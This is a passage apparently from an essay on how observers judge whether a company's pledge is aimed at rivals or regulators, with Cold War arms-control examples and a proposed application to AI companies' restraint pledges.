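It is more useful to ask whether the company would have done the same thing without one of the audiences. Suppose a pledge is worth $3 million to a company because of how rivals react and $4 million because of how regulators react. If the pledge costs $5 million, the company needs both audiences, and it makes no sense to ask which one the pledge was for. If it costs $3.5 million, only the regulators' reaction would be enough by itself. If it costs $2 million, either reaction would be enough. Observers can also divide an act into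 parts and ask whom each part was for. The Soviet government began its moratorium on nuclear tests on the anniversary of Hiroshima to reach the world's newspapers, but the seismometers in boreholes were for those who wanted to check that testing had stopped.

Another objection is that nobody can observe intentions. Yarhi-Milo studied how officials judged their adversaries' intentions but declined to say whether the officials were right, because she would first have had to establish what Soviet and Nazi leaders intended.

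Saying that a company meant a practice for regulators amounts to predicting that it will drop the practice, or let it slide, when regulators stop caring. Anyone can check this prediction later without knowing what the company intended. But regulators may never stop caring, in which case the prediction goes untested and a rival has to decide without that evidence.

Yarhi-Milo's work suggests a more troubling version of the objection. She argues that officials who already distrust an adversary tend to attribute its reassuring acts to economic or domestic political interests. The tests encourage the same reasoning. A suspicious observer can nearly always find a second audience for a rival's friendly act and use it to dismiss the act. Jack Matlock avoided this in 1986 by writing down in advance what would change his mind. AI companies and the people who study them could do the same. Someone who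 thinks OpenAI's restraint in 2026 was aimed only at Congress should be able to say now what OpenAI would do differently in 2028 if that were wrong.

The remaining objection is that companies will imitate these features once they know about them, and they surely will, starting with the easiest. Any company can add a condition about rivals to a pledge, or hold a private meeting just to mention it later. If conditional terms came to appear in 90% of statements to rivals and 80% of other statements, the ratio of the two rates would drop from 3 to about 1.1. Airlines seem to have adapted to their 1994 settlement in a similar way, if the government is right about the "flashing" of fares that Air Freight News described.

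A company with a sincere message for its rivals may have its lawyers remove the conditions and dates, because a court could treat them as evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies that want public approval may also copy the style of a real offer. The wording of public statements could therefore become a poor guide to whom they are addressed.

Exposure and persistence are harder to imitate, because a company must actually take the risk or keep up the practice. A hostile company could keep its promises for years with nobody watching, hoping to deceive a rival at the end, but during those years the rival would have had the careful conduct it wanted. The rival would lose out only if it then risked something on the company's goodwill that was worth more to a hostile company than what it had given up by keeping its promises.
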